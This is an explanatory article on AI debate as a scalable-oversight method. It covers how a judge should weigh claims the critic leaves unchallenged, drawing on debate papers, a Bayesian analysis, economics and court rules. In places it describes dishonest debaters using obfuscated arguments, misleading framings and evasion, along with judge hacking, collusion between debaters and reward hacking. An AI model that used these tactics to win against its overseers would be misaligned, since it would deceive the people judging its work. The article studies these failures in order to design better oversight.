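# When a judge may rely on AI claims in debate: unchallenged claims, cross-examination and the evidence

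## What AI debate is and why a judge needs a rule for relying on claims

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that their overseers lack the time or skill to evaluate.

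The problem comes from training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once they can't, training pushes the model towards sounding truthful whether or not what it says is true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

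*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need too long to confirm that even one contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted. If a second AI looks for flaws and points to a few lines, a person can judge those lines quickly. Research is even harder to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent carrying out a social science project. The agent makes many choices that could have gone another way, and it is subject to unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one.

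In both examples, the judge examines only a small part of the work but rewards or acts on all of it, so the judge needs a good reason to trust the rest.

### The 2018 game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
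5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to reward whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. The judge treats that line as evidence about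 the rest because both debaters had an incentive to pick their strongest points.

All of this assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the authors hope that in every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the assumption an empirical matter, and it can fail because of the judge as well as the debaters. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debater may also need a premise that its opponent accepts but the judge doesn't.

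In the 2018 game, the two debaters have the same role. Many later versions instead have a proposer, which gives an answer and claims supporting it, and a critic, which is rewarded for attacking them.

Multi-agent "debate" is a different technique in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote, to improve their own accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish it from debate before a judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The distinction matters because a majority vote needs no judge, and the discussion before it need not reward anyone for exposing an error. Multi-agent debate also has a mixed record of improving answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite a finding that on reasoning tasks it did no better than a plain vote over the same number of model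 responses.

### How a dispute shrinks

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. The proposer submits a large, complex change to a program. The critic, acting as code reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it step by step on that input. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the proposer said. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented.

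At this point the judge can look up the version number without reading the whole change or understanding the function. This narrowing is called recursion. One disputed claim becomes the only subject of the next round, and this repeats until the remaining claim is small enough to check.

The judge learns very little from the version number alone, though. If it matches the documentation, the judge knows that one objection failed, and accepts the other steps of the trace because the critic didn't challenge them. If it doesn't match, the critic wins, even though a different version of the library could still return the same value for this call. The critic's win then depends on the proposer having had a chance to point this out and not doing so. In both cases, the judge checks one fact and accepts many others because a debater with a reason to dispute them didn't.

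### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. It covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The debate needs only polynomially many statements.

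Alternating turns let a judge settle harder questions than it could alone. A judge working alone can settle the questions it can compute, which form the class P. If one AI may give the judge a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle any question where "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the proposer can win only if some *x* convinces the judge against every possible *y*. This is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". By a standard result, formulas with polynomially many of these alternations cover all of PSPACE, and a debate has the same structure as such a formula.

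For example, suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. The proposer must also give the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, at least one half-count is false too, and the critic names it. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and this repeats until a single number remains after about 100 rounds. The judge only has to do the subtractions and test whether that last number is prime.

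The critic has a much harder job, because at every round it has to know which half-count is false. The theorem deals with this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since no practical AI will solve all of PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work further, proving that for essentially the same class of problems the judge need read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. This proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so neither result shows whether a real critic can find the false step.

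### Training a model and helping someone decide

Debate has two uses, and the critic's silence is worth something different in each.

In training, the judge's verdict is a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. The model plays both proposer and critic, under different prompts. The proposer writes a solution and the critic writes an attack on it. A weaker model, which the researchers left unchanged, then votes eight times on whether the proposer should win. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. After training, the debate is no longer required, so the 2018 game can stop after step two, with the answer. However, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, would keep training the model while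 it is in use, so that its honesty does not drift.

The other use of debate is to help someone reach a decision. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant in the debate condition read one debate between two copies of the same AI model and then chose between two statements. The researchers had not trained the model to debate.

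Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI by having people play the debaters' parts, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that a single transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. Training is supposed to produce opponents who do. Without it, a critic may be silent because the claim is true or because it missed the flaw. But training also puts debaters in front of the same judge many times, so they can learn the judge's systematic errors. Winning by exploiting those errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

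Many experiments fall between the two uses. Kenton and colleagues tested untrained debaters in 2024 as a stand-in for debate training. They noted that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters whose training has converged. A poor result from such a test is therefore weaker evidence against debate training than it may seem.

### What researchers compare debate with

The simplest baseline is the judge's unaided answer. Carro and colleagues asked participants for an answer before and after the debate, to avoid mistaking participants' prior knowledge for an effect of the debate.

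The usual alternative to debate is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer with no opponent. In the original version, the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits, so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues concede that making half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Open consultancy is a fairer test because the consultant chooses its own answer.

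Neither version shows whether the debaters' replies to each other matter. To test this, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer and neither consultant has seen the other's claims. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from refutation. This comparison is the most relevant to unchallenged claims, because the consultants have no chance to challenge each other.

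Experimenters also have to decide how the judge is weaker than the debaters. Under information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this as a substitute for superior intelligence. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories, of which the judge saw only short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge can rely on these quotations because neither debater can fake them. With an ability gap, the judge sees everything but reasons less well. Elasky and colleagues show a weaker model the whole problem and the proposed solution, but the model still has to work out whether the solution is right, which it can't do just by checking quotations.

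The right baseline depends on whether the judge has less information than the debaters or less ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses consultancy as the baseline for an information gap and the judge model's own performance for an ability gap. That seems sensible, because a judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess, so beating the unaided answer is easy. A judge who can see all the material improves only if the arguments add something. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both designs. Hiding a text limits only what the judge knows, but future AI systems will probably also reason and persuade better than people. A weak AI judge may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

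### Three choices in every protocol

A debate protocol is the set of rules for the game and the verdict. It has to specify how far the judge may rely on an unchallenged claim, meaning one that the other side could have objected to but did not. Irving and colleagues built an informal game in which two people argue over whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player states a pixel's colour and the other declines to reveal that pixel, Irving and colleagues count this as an admission that the statement is true.

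The protocol also needs a way to settle challenges. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer writes out every step of a computation. The critic either accepts the whole computation or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can win by showing that the argument would fail if a few small pieces of evidence were wrong. Some protocols add cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate.

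A debate protocol also needs a default verdict for when nobody has shown a flaw. In classic protocols, as Buhl and colleagues describe them, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so the burden of proof lies with the critic. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, puts the burden on the proposer instead. The critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's claims, the proposer has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, and the critic wins if neither side can locate a flaw. The difference matters most for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if both know that one exists. Such arguments succeed when the burden is on the critic. Shifting it to the proposer stops them but, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, also rejects some correct arguments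 that depend too delicately on their parts.

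## What an unchallenged claim is worth

When a critic doesn't challenge a claim, the judge has to decide how much weight to give that silence. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues gave judges explicit rules for this and explained why they thought some of them were wrong. The rules came from experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019.

### The 2020 instructions

The questions were short physics puzzles that confuse most people. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

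In each round, both debaters give an argument made of a few claims, and each can object to parts of the other's argument. A debater who faces an objection can cede it, which adds the objection to that debater's own argument, or contest it. (The rules call this "challenging" the objection.) One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. A claim can therefore come out of a round in one of three states:

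- The other debater raised no objection to it.
- The other debater objected, and the claim's owner ceded the objection.
- The other debater objected, and the claim's owner contested the objection.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. Under that assumption, a debater who has clearly lied should lose, and the judge can take a claim as true if both debaters accept it. This approach is attractive because spotting a lie can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments about a subject the judge doesn't understand.

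Even an honest debater may accept a false claim because it doesn't know any better, so a judge who trusts agreed claims is also assuming that the honest debater knows enough to notice the error.

Sometimes a debate stops early because the debaters have ceded every objection. The rules then tell the judge to assume two more things:

- If the debaters had argued out any of the ceded objections, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
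- No other claim has an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

The judge makes these assumptions only if the debate ended before its maximum number of rounds. If it reached the maximum, a debater may have left an objection unanswered because there were no rounds left, so the judge has to decide on the arguments alone.

### Why the judge may be wrong when both debaters lie

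Often neither debater will be honest, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy for both. Suppose an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time when the judge follows these instructions. A dishonest debater facing an honest one then wins less than half the time, and could raise that to half by becoming honest too. It doesn't matter how the judge decides between two dishonest debaters, because debaters who play optimally are both honest.

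I think of this as a sound argument from a demanding premise, because honesty has to win against *every* dishonest strategy.

That includes strategies for exploiting the judge's trust in agreed claims, such as making a false claim that the honest debater can't recognise as false.

The argument also describes only where training should end up. During training, both debaters may be lying to different degrees, and training depends on the judge's verdicts. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge might reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty without reliably preferring one lie to ten. Training would then have no gradient, meaning no series of small improvements that each earn a bit more reward. A reader replied under the post that the debater with more blatant lies would tend to get caught first, which would supply a gradient, but noted that this depends on how much judges reward a debater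 for being right about irrelevant points.

None of this helps a judge who is deciding from a single debate. If both debaters are wrong about a claim, a judge who takes their agreement as proof is wrong too, whatever the best strategy would have been.

### Why a debater cedes an objection or keeps quiet

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions for debates with no contested objections did not describe how a judge should update. This is hard to specify because what the judge should infer from silence depends on how debaters decide when to object, which depends partly on what they expect the judge to infer.

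They illustrate this with a dishonest debater who currently has a 10% chance of winning. It gains by raising any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success. The honest debater gains by contesting that objection only if doing so makes it more likely to win than ceding would.

Suppose the objection would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater contests it, its outcome decides the whole debate, and they win 85% of the time. If ceding the objection would only lower their chance of winning from 90% to 88%, ceding is the better choice. The judge then assumes the objection would more likely than not have succeeded, when it would have failed 85% of the time.

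The assumption about unchallenged claims can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the honest debater, with its 90% chance of winning, notices an objection that the judge would accept 80% of the time. If it raises the objection, the dishonest debater will contest it, since a 20% chance of winning is better than 10%. The honest debater's chance would fall from 90% to 80%, so it says nothing. The judge then wrongly concludes that there was no good objection.

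Both failures happen because one contested objection decides the whole debate. In a discussion under Abram Demski's post *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano described newer rules in which the debaters return to the original question after settling a disputed claim. A debater who made an untenable claim would still be penalized for it eventually. That should make it less risky to raise a good objection, but it doesn't remove the circularity, since debaters would still choose their objections based on how they expect the judge to react.

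### How far silence should move the judge

If the judge knows how often the critic objects to true and false claims, Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the judge learns whether the critic objects. Let *d* be the chance that the critic challenges a false claim, and *f* the chance that it challenges a true one. A claim is true and unchallenged with probability *p*(1 − *f*), and false and unchallenged with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Therefore:

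P(true given silence) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true, so *p* = 0.7. If the critic challenges 10% of the true claims, 63 true claims go unchallenged. If it challenges 80% of the 30 false claims, 6 false claims go unchallenged. So 63 of the 69 unchallenged claims are true, or about 91%.

Now suppose the critic challenges only 10% of the false claims. That leaves 27 false claims unchallenged, so 63 of the 90 unchallenged claims are true, which is the same 70% the judge started with. This critic challenges true claims as often as false ones, so the judge learns nothing when it leaves a claim unchallenged.

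More generally, silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). The table shows some other cases, all starting from *p* = 0.7.

| Chance of challenging a false claim (*d*) | Chance of challenging a true claim (*f*) | Share of claims left unchallenged | P(true given silence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 64% | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 69% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.5% | 0.82 |
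| 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 56% | 0.63 |

The critic in the third row objects to nearly everything. Its silence is fairly good evidence that a claim is true, but it is rarely silent. In the last row, silence makes the claim *less* likely to be true. This could happen if false claims tend to be smooth and vague while true ones contain awkward details that are easy to attack.

Researchers can estimate *d* and *f* by running debates about claims whose truth they already know. It is harder to establish that the estimates also hold for claims nobody can check. Both *p* and *d* can also fall, because a proposer that learns which false claims go unchallenged will make more of them.

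The same reasoning applies to ceded objections, whose value as evidence depends on how much more often a debater cedes good objections than bad ones. If half of all objections are good, and a debater cedes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, then a ceded objection is good with probability 0.67. In the 10% example, the honest debater cedes a bad objection because fighting it isn't worth the risk, and every case like that weakens the inference that a ceded objection is good.

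### Long arguments

A judge who accepts claims because nobody challenged them usually does so for many claims in the same debate. Suppose an argument needs 50 claims to all be true, and each is 99% likely to be true given that nobody challenged it. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each claim is instead 91% likely to be true, as in the earlier example, that chance is about 1%.

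The probability that all the claims are true depends on how their errors are related. It could be as high as 0.99 if the errors all tend to occur together, but it is only 0.5 if no two ever do. A judge who doesn't know how the errors are related can't narrow that range much.

For 50 independent claims to have a 90% chance of all being true, each must have about a 99.8% chance. With *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, the critic would have to challenge about 99.6% of false claims to reach that level, which is a very high standard for work the judge can't check.

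However, the critic can defeat an argument that needs all its claims by exposing one false claim. If an argument contains five false claims and the critic has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 83% of the time. Careless arguments are therefore fairly easy to defeat. A proposer trying to deceive the judge does better with a single false claim, placed where the critic is weakest. The relevant *d* is the critic's success rate against that kind of claim, which may be much lower than its average.

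### When a critic's silence is evidence

Silence supports a claim only if *d* is greater than *f*. For *d* to be high, the critic has to notice the flaw, have room to raise it and expect to gain by doing so. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so a critic that notices 90% of false claims, has room to raise 90% of the flaws it notices and finds it worthwhile to raise 90% of those will challenge only about 73% of false claims.

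The critic must be able to find the flaw, which it can't do when the argument is obfuscated. It must also get the judge to see the flaw, and in experiments with AI judges, critics have detected flaws that the judges did not accept. A critic that expects the judge to reject a correct objection may not raise it.

An unchallenged claim is weaker evidence when the debater had little room to object. The 2020 rules limited a debater's objections to a total of 250 characters per round. A debater with three good objections might have room for only one, and its silence about the other two claims would mean very little. Similarly, if a protocol lets the critic dispute only one step and it disputes step 12, the judge learns that step 12 looked like the best target, but learns much less about step 30.

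The worth of an unchallenged claim also depends on how many rounds remain. In his answer to Demski, Christiano proposed that if *N* rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume its author could have defended it in a debate of *N* rounds. With no rounds left, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. He added that even at the end of training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much by contesting the statement. He called it an open research question what a judge can conclude about two competing answers that are both defensible in this sense.

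Demski pointed out that debaters who know when the debate will end can save indefensible claims for the last turn. One turn earlier, they can make claims that would take two turns to refute, and the same problem extends back through the earlier turns. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn, so that a claim gets the same expected amount of scrutiny whenever it is made. For short debates, Christiano proposed that judges fall back on their own prior beliefs. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no time left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are self-evident.

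**A reward for upheld objections and a penalty for rejected ones.** Suppose the critic gains *R* if the judge upholds its objection and loses *C* if the judge rejects it. If the objection has a chance *s* of success, the critic gains on average by objecting when *sR* > (1 − *s*)*C*, or *s* > *C*/(*R* + *C*). When *C* is zero, the critic always gains on average by objecting, so it objects to true and false claims alike. When *C* is nine times *R*, the critic objects only if it is more than 90% confident of success, which lowers both *f* and *d*.

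Under the 2020 rules, a debater who raises an objection risks its current chance of winning. A debater with a 90% chance therefore keeps quiet about many good objections, while one with a 10% chance will try almost any objection. So silence from the losing side is better evidence that there is no good objection than silence from the winning side.

Demski proposed a different reward in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Scores add up during the debate, and a debater does better by honestly conceding a point than by defending it dishonestly. A debater who has given one dishonest answer has no reason to give another. In a zero-sum debate, however, a dishonest debater gains by attacking every honest argument, even if the attack will probably fail. Demski acknowledges that honesty may not be the only equilibrium under his scheme, because every good argument may have a bad objection that convinces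 the judge at first.

All these incentives work only if debaters can estimate their chances, and language models have been poor at this. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten models available in early 2025. On average, the models put their chance of winning at 73% after their opening speeches, before they had seen the other side's case, and at 83% by the final round. In 62% of the debates, both sides claimed a chance above 75%. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57% by the end. These models had no special training in debate, and such training might correct the problem. But if a debater misjudges both its position and its objections, it is hard for a judge to know what to infer when it leaves a claim unchallenged.

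**No shared blind spots.** The proposer and the critic are often copies of the same model, so they may share the same false beliefs. Suppose that of the 30 false claims in the earlier example, 20 are slips and 10 come from misconceptions that both debaters share. The critic challenges all 20 slips, but it challenges the misconceptions only as often as it challenges true claims, which is one time in 10. Nine false claims then remain unchallenged alongside 63 true ones, so an unchallenged claim is true with probability 0.875. A critic trained on different data might help, but more copies of this critic won't, because they share the same misconceptions.

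The two debaters must not collude to leave each other's false claims unchallenged. A zero-sum reward discourages this, because a debater who stays silent about a flaw gives up a chance to win. The reward may not be enough if the debaters also care about something outside the debate, such as getting the judge to approve code that both want used.

### What economists say about interested parties

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which someone must make a decision using information from people who care about the result. In the simplest case, there is one interested party, such as a seller who can either prove a product's quality or keep quiet. Buyers who know that sellers can prove quality assume the worst about any who keep quiet, so sellers of the best grade prove theirs. Sellers of the second-best grade then do the same, so that buyers don't confuse them with sellers of something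 worse. This continues until only the worst grade goes unproved.

In this case, silence counts against the silent party, since the buyer knows what the seller could have shown and why it would want to. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' preferences. Otherwise, competition isn't generally sufficient, but when the parties' interests are opposed enough, it can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication.

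That last result is encouraging for debate, where the judge is neither well informed nor as sophisticated as the debaters. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full disclosure is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A zero-sum debate seems to meet this condition, because one debater always gains when the judge learns that a claim is false.

However, Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties provide verifiable information. A critic does not prove a step wrong by saying so, and the judge may be unable to tell a good objection from a bad one. Their result therefore fits debates about a hidden text with genuine quotations better than debates about difficult reasoning.

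In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied what a listener should infer from the arguments that debaters leave out. In their model, each of five facts supports one of two sides, and the listener wants to choose the side that most of the facts support. The debaters know all five facts and the listener knows none. Each debater can show only facts that favour their own side, and the listener has time for just two facts in total.

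If the listener hears only one debater and accepts any two supporting facts as enough, the listener makes the wrong choice in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of facts. The best rule reduces this to three. Under that rule, one debater presents a fact and the other replies, but only certain replies count as good answers to a given fact. A reply can therefore be weak because of what the debater failed to mention.

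People seem to make this kind of inference naturally. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. One side cites an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The other side has favourable reports for both Wednesday and Thursday, but can cite only one. About 69% of the 58 students thought Wednesday was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a debater who answers with Thursday seems to admit that Wednesday's report was unfavourable. This inference depends on everyone expecting Wednesday to come next. Listeners can infer much less from an omission when they have no shared expectation about what a debater would mention.

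Treating every omission as an admission can also lead to mistakes. In one equilibrium of the model, each debater goes through the facts in order and presents the first one that helps it, and the listener takes any fact that a debater skips as supporting the other side. These inferences are correct, but the listener still makes mistakes in seven of 32 cases, because two arguments don't reveal enough about the remaining facts.

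Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule, very close to AI debate, under which the listener always makes the right choice. The first debater lists three facts that it says are on its side, and it may lie. The second debater wins if it can show that one of the three claims is false. If at least three facts really do support the first debater, it lists three of those and nobody can refute it. Otherwise, any list of three has to include a false claim, and the second debater exposes it. The listener sees proof about one fact at most.

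This works because the second debater knows everything, can prove what it knows and wants to win. In the formula, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0. If the second debater had an independent 20% chance of overlooking each false claim, the listener would be wrong in about 2.2 of the 32 cases on average. About nine-tenths of those mistakes would come from lists with a single false claim, the same weakness a deceptive proposer can exploit in a long argument.

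Glazer and Rubinstein cite Lipman and Seppi (1995), whose model needs much less proof. In that model, even if the parties can prove only a little, there is an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless the other refutes its claim. This supports the general idea of trusting unchallenged claims, but such an equilibrium still requires that the other party can refute a false claim and wants to.

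Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, adding a party can leave the decision-maker worse off, because parties may disclose less as others disclose more. This is a risk for anyone who wants to make objections costly or add critics to a debate. For instance, one critic working alone might challenge 80% of false claims. If adding a second led each to challenge only 50%, the two together would catch 75%, assuming they work independently. The judge would then have less reason to trust an unchallenged claim than with one critic.

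### Courts and debating competitions

English courts also have a rule about unchallenged claims. Under *Browne v Dunn* (1893), a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must generally challenge it in cross-examination. The UK Supreme Court applied the rule to an expert witness in *TUI UK Ltd (Respondent) v Griffiths (Appellant)* (2023). Mr Griffiths had fallen seriously ill at an all-inclusive hotel in Turkey and sued the travel company TUI. His expert's report supported the claim that the hotel's food or drink was to blame. According to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court* (2023), TUI did not cross-examine the expert and criticised the report only in its closing submissions. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the expert had not fully considered other causes. The Supreme Court reversed this decision and found, based on the report, that Mr Griffiths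 had proved his case.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court holds that courts must generally accept uncontroverted evidence* (2024) explains that the rule is meant to make the trial fair by giving the witness a chance to answer criticism. So a court may have to accept a report that has real weaknesses. Still, the rule probably makes silence more informative, since a party that will lose the right to object later has a strong reason to object now. The court also allowed exceptions, and Hogan Lovells mentions cases where long cross-examination would be disproportionate, for example because the judge has limited the time for it. This matches the condition that a critic must have had an opportunity to object.

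Under US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 8(b)(6), a party admits an allegation, other than one about the amount of damages, if it has to respond and doesn't deny it. Under Rule 8(b)(5), a party that doesn't know enough to form a belief about an allegation can say so, and this has the effect of a denial. A similar option could be useful in AI debate, because when a critic says nothing, the judge can't tell whether it checked the claim and found no problem or was unable to check it. Letting the critic answer "I can't tell" would separate the two cases. But if that answer counted as a denial and carried no penalty, a critic rewarded for winning would use it all the time.

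Competitive debaters call an argument "dropped" if the other side never answered it. Demski describes a high-school debate rule in which an unrefuted statement stands unless it is obviously false, and a refutation succeeds unless someone refutes it in turn. He rejected this rule for judging AI debates. It rewards debaters for keeping track of the arguments, which is part of the skill tested in a competition, but the judge of an AI debate wants to know what is true, and a debater can drop a false claim by mistake.

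Prasad and Nguyen gave the AI judges in their experiment a more careful procedure, which was to assess each dropped argument on its logic and evidence first, as if nobody had dropped it, and then consider whether the lack of a response weakened the other side's case. This resembles the formula above because the judge starts with a probability based on the argument itself and then adjusts it for the silence. However, the prompt didn't include how often debaters miss bad arguments, so the judges had to guess the size of the adjustment.

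The debaters had a different prompt, which said that dropped arguments count as conceded. That gave them a reason to answer every important argument, so the ones they left unanswered should be more informative. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the debates were about policy questions with no agreed right answer. The six AI judges who assessed each debate also disagreed often, and were unanimous in only 38% of cases. The side opposing the motion won 72% of the time, and Prasad and Nguyen could not explain why.

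*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a stricter standard. The judge should decide with high confidence only after getting a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. The judge could remain unconvinced even if one debater is clearer, more cooperative and better at responding to every point. This protects the judge when the critic has missed something. But the judge must understand enough of the argument to find it convincing, so the standard is hardest to meet for long and difficult arguments, where the judge most needs to rely on the critic.

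## How a challenge is made and narrowed down

Most debate protocols try to narrow a dispute until the judge can understand what remains. OpenAI's 2019 series of debates between people began without a rule for doing this. The debaters took turns writing free text, much as in the 2018 game of Irving and colleagues, and each statement could be up to 350 characters long.

### Why free-text debates failed

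Barnes and colleagues first showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They planned to test whether a debate helped these judges more than a single explanation that might argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, so the researchers brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

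The researchers then stopped looking for small statistical gains and set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes, which informal debates did not meet. They reasoned that honesty needs a systematic advantage, and that if it has one, judges should pick the right answer almost every time.

The physics puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The researchers wanted puzzles that the debaters could reliably answer but attentive judges often got wrong. One about slinkies was a problem because videos show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why. Without an explanation, a debater gives the opponent no reasoning to attack.

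The main difficulty was getting the dishonest debater to give a definite answer. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or called them too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and the two sides often just repeated their best points in slightly different words.

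Dishonest debaters also gained by controlling how everyone approached the problem. They could break it down in a misleading way and then make only true claims. In the puzzle about the floating ice cube with an air bubble in it, a debater could say that the bubble takes up space below the waterline and that the air escapes when the ice melts, so the water level must fall. Both claims about the bubble can be true, but the level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water with or without a bubble. An honest debater who begins by answering this argument is already discussing the bubble's volume, which doesn't affect the answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own.

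Barnes and colleagues based these conclusions mostly on debates within their own team, and they give no success rates. So their account is good evidence that these tactics exist, but it doesn't show how often they work.

### The structured round

The 2020 rules replaced free text. In full, they work as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
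3. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can be to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
4. Each debater cedes or contests each objection.
5. If there are contested objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and the number of rounds left falls by one.
6. When no rounds are left, or no contested objections remain, the judge decides whether the latest claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

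The judge sees the earlier rounds too, but only to understand what the last claim means.

Because the debaters write at the same time, neither gains from going first or last. Both also have to present an argument, so the honest debater is never limited to attacking the other side's description of the problem. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had worried that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, a familiar problem in competitive policy debate, but in this format each debater does both.

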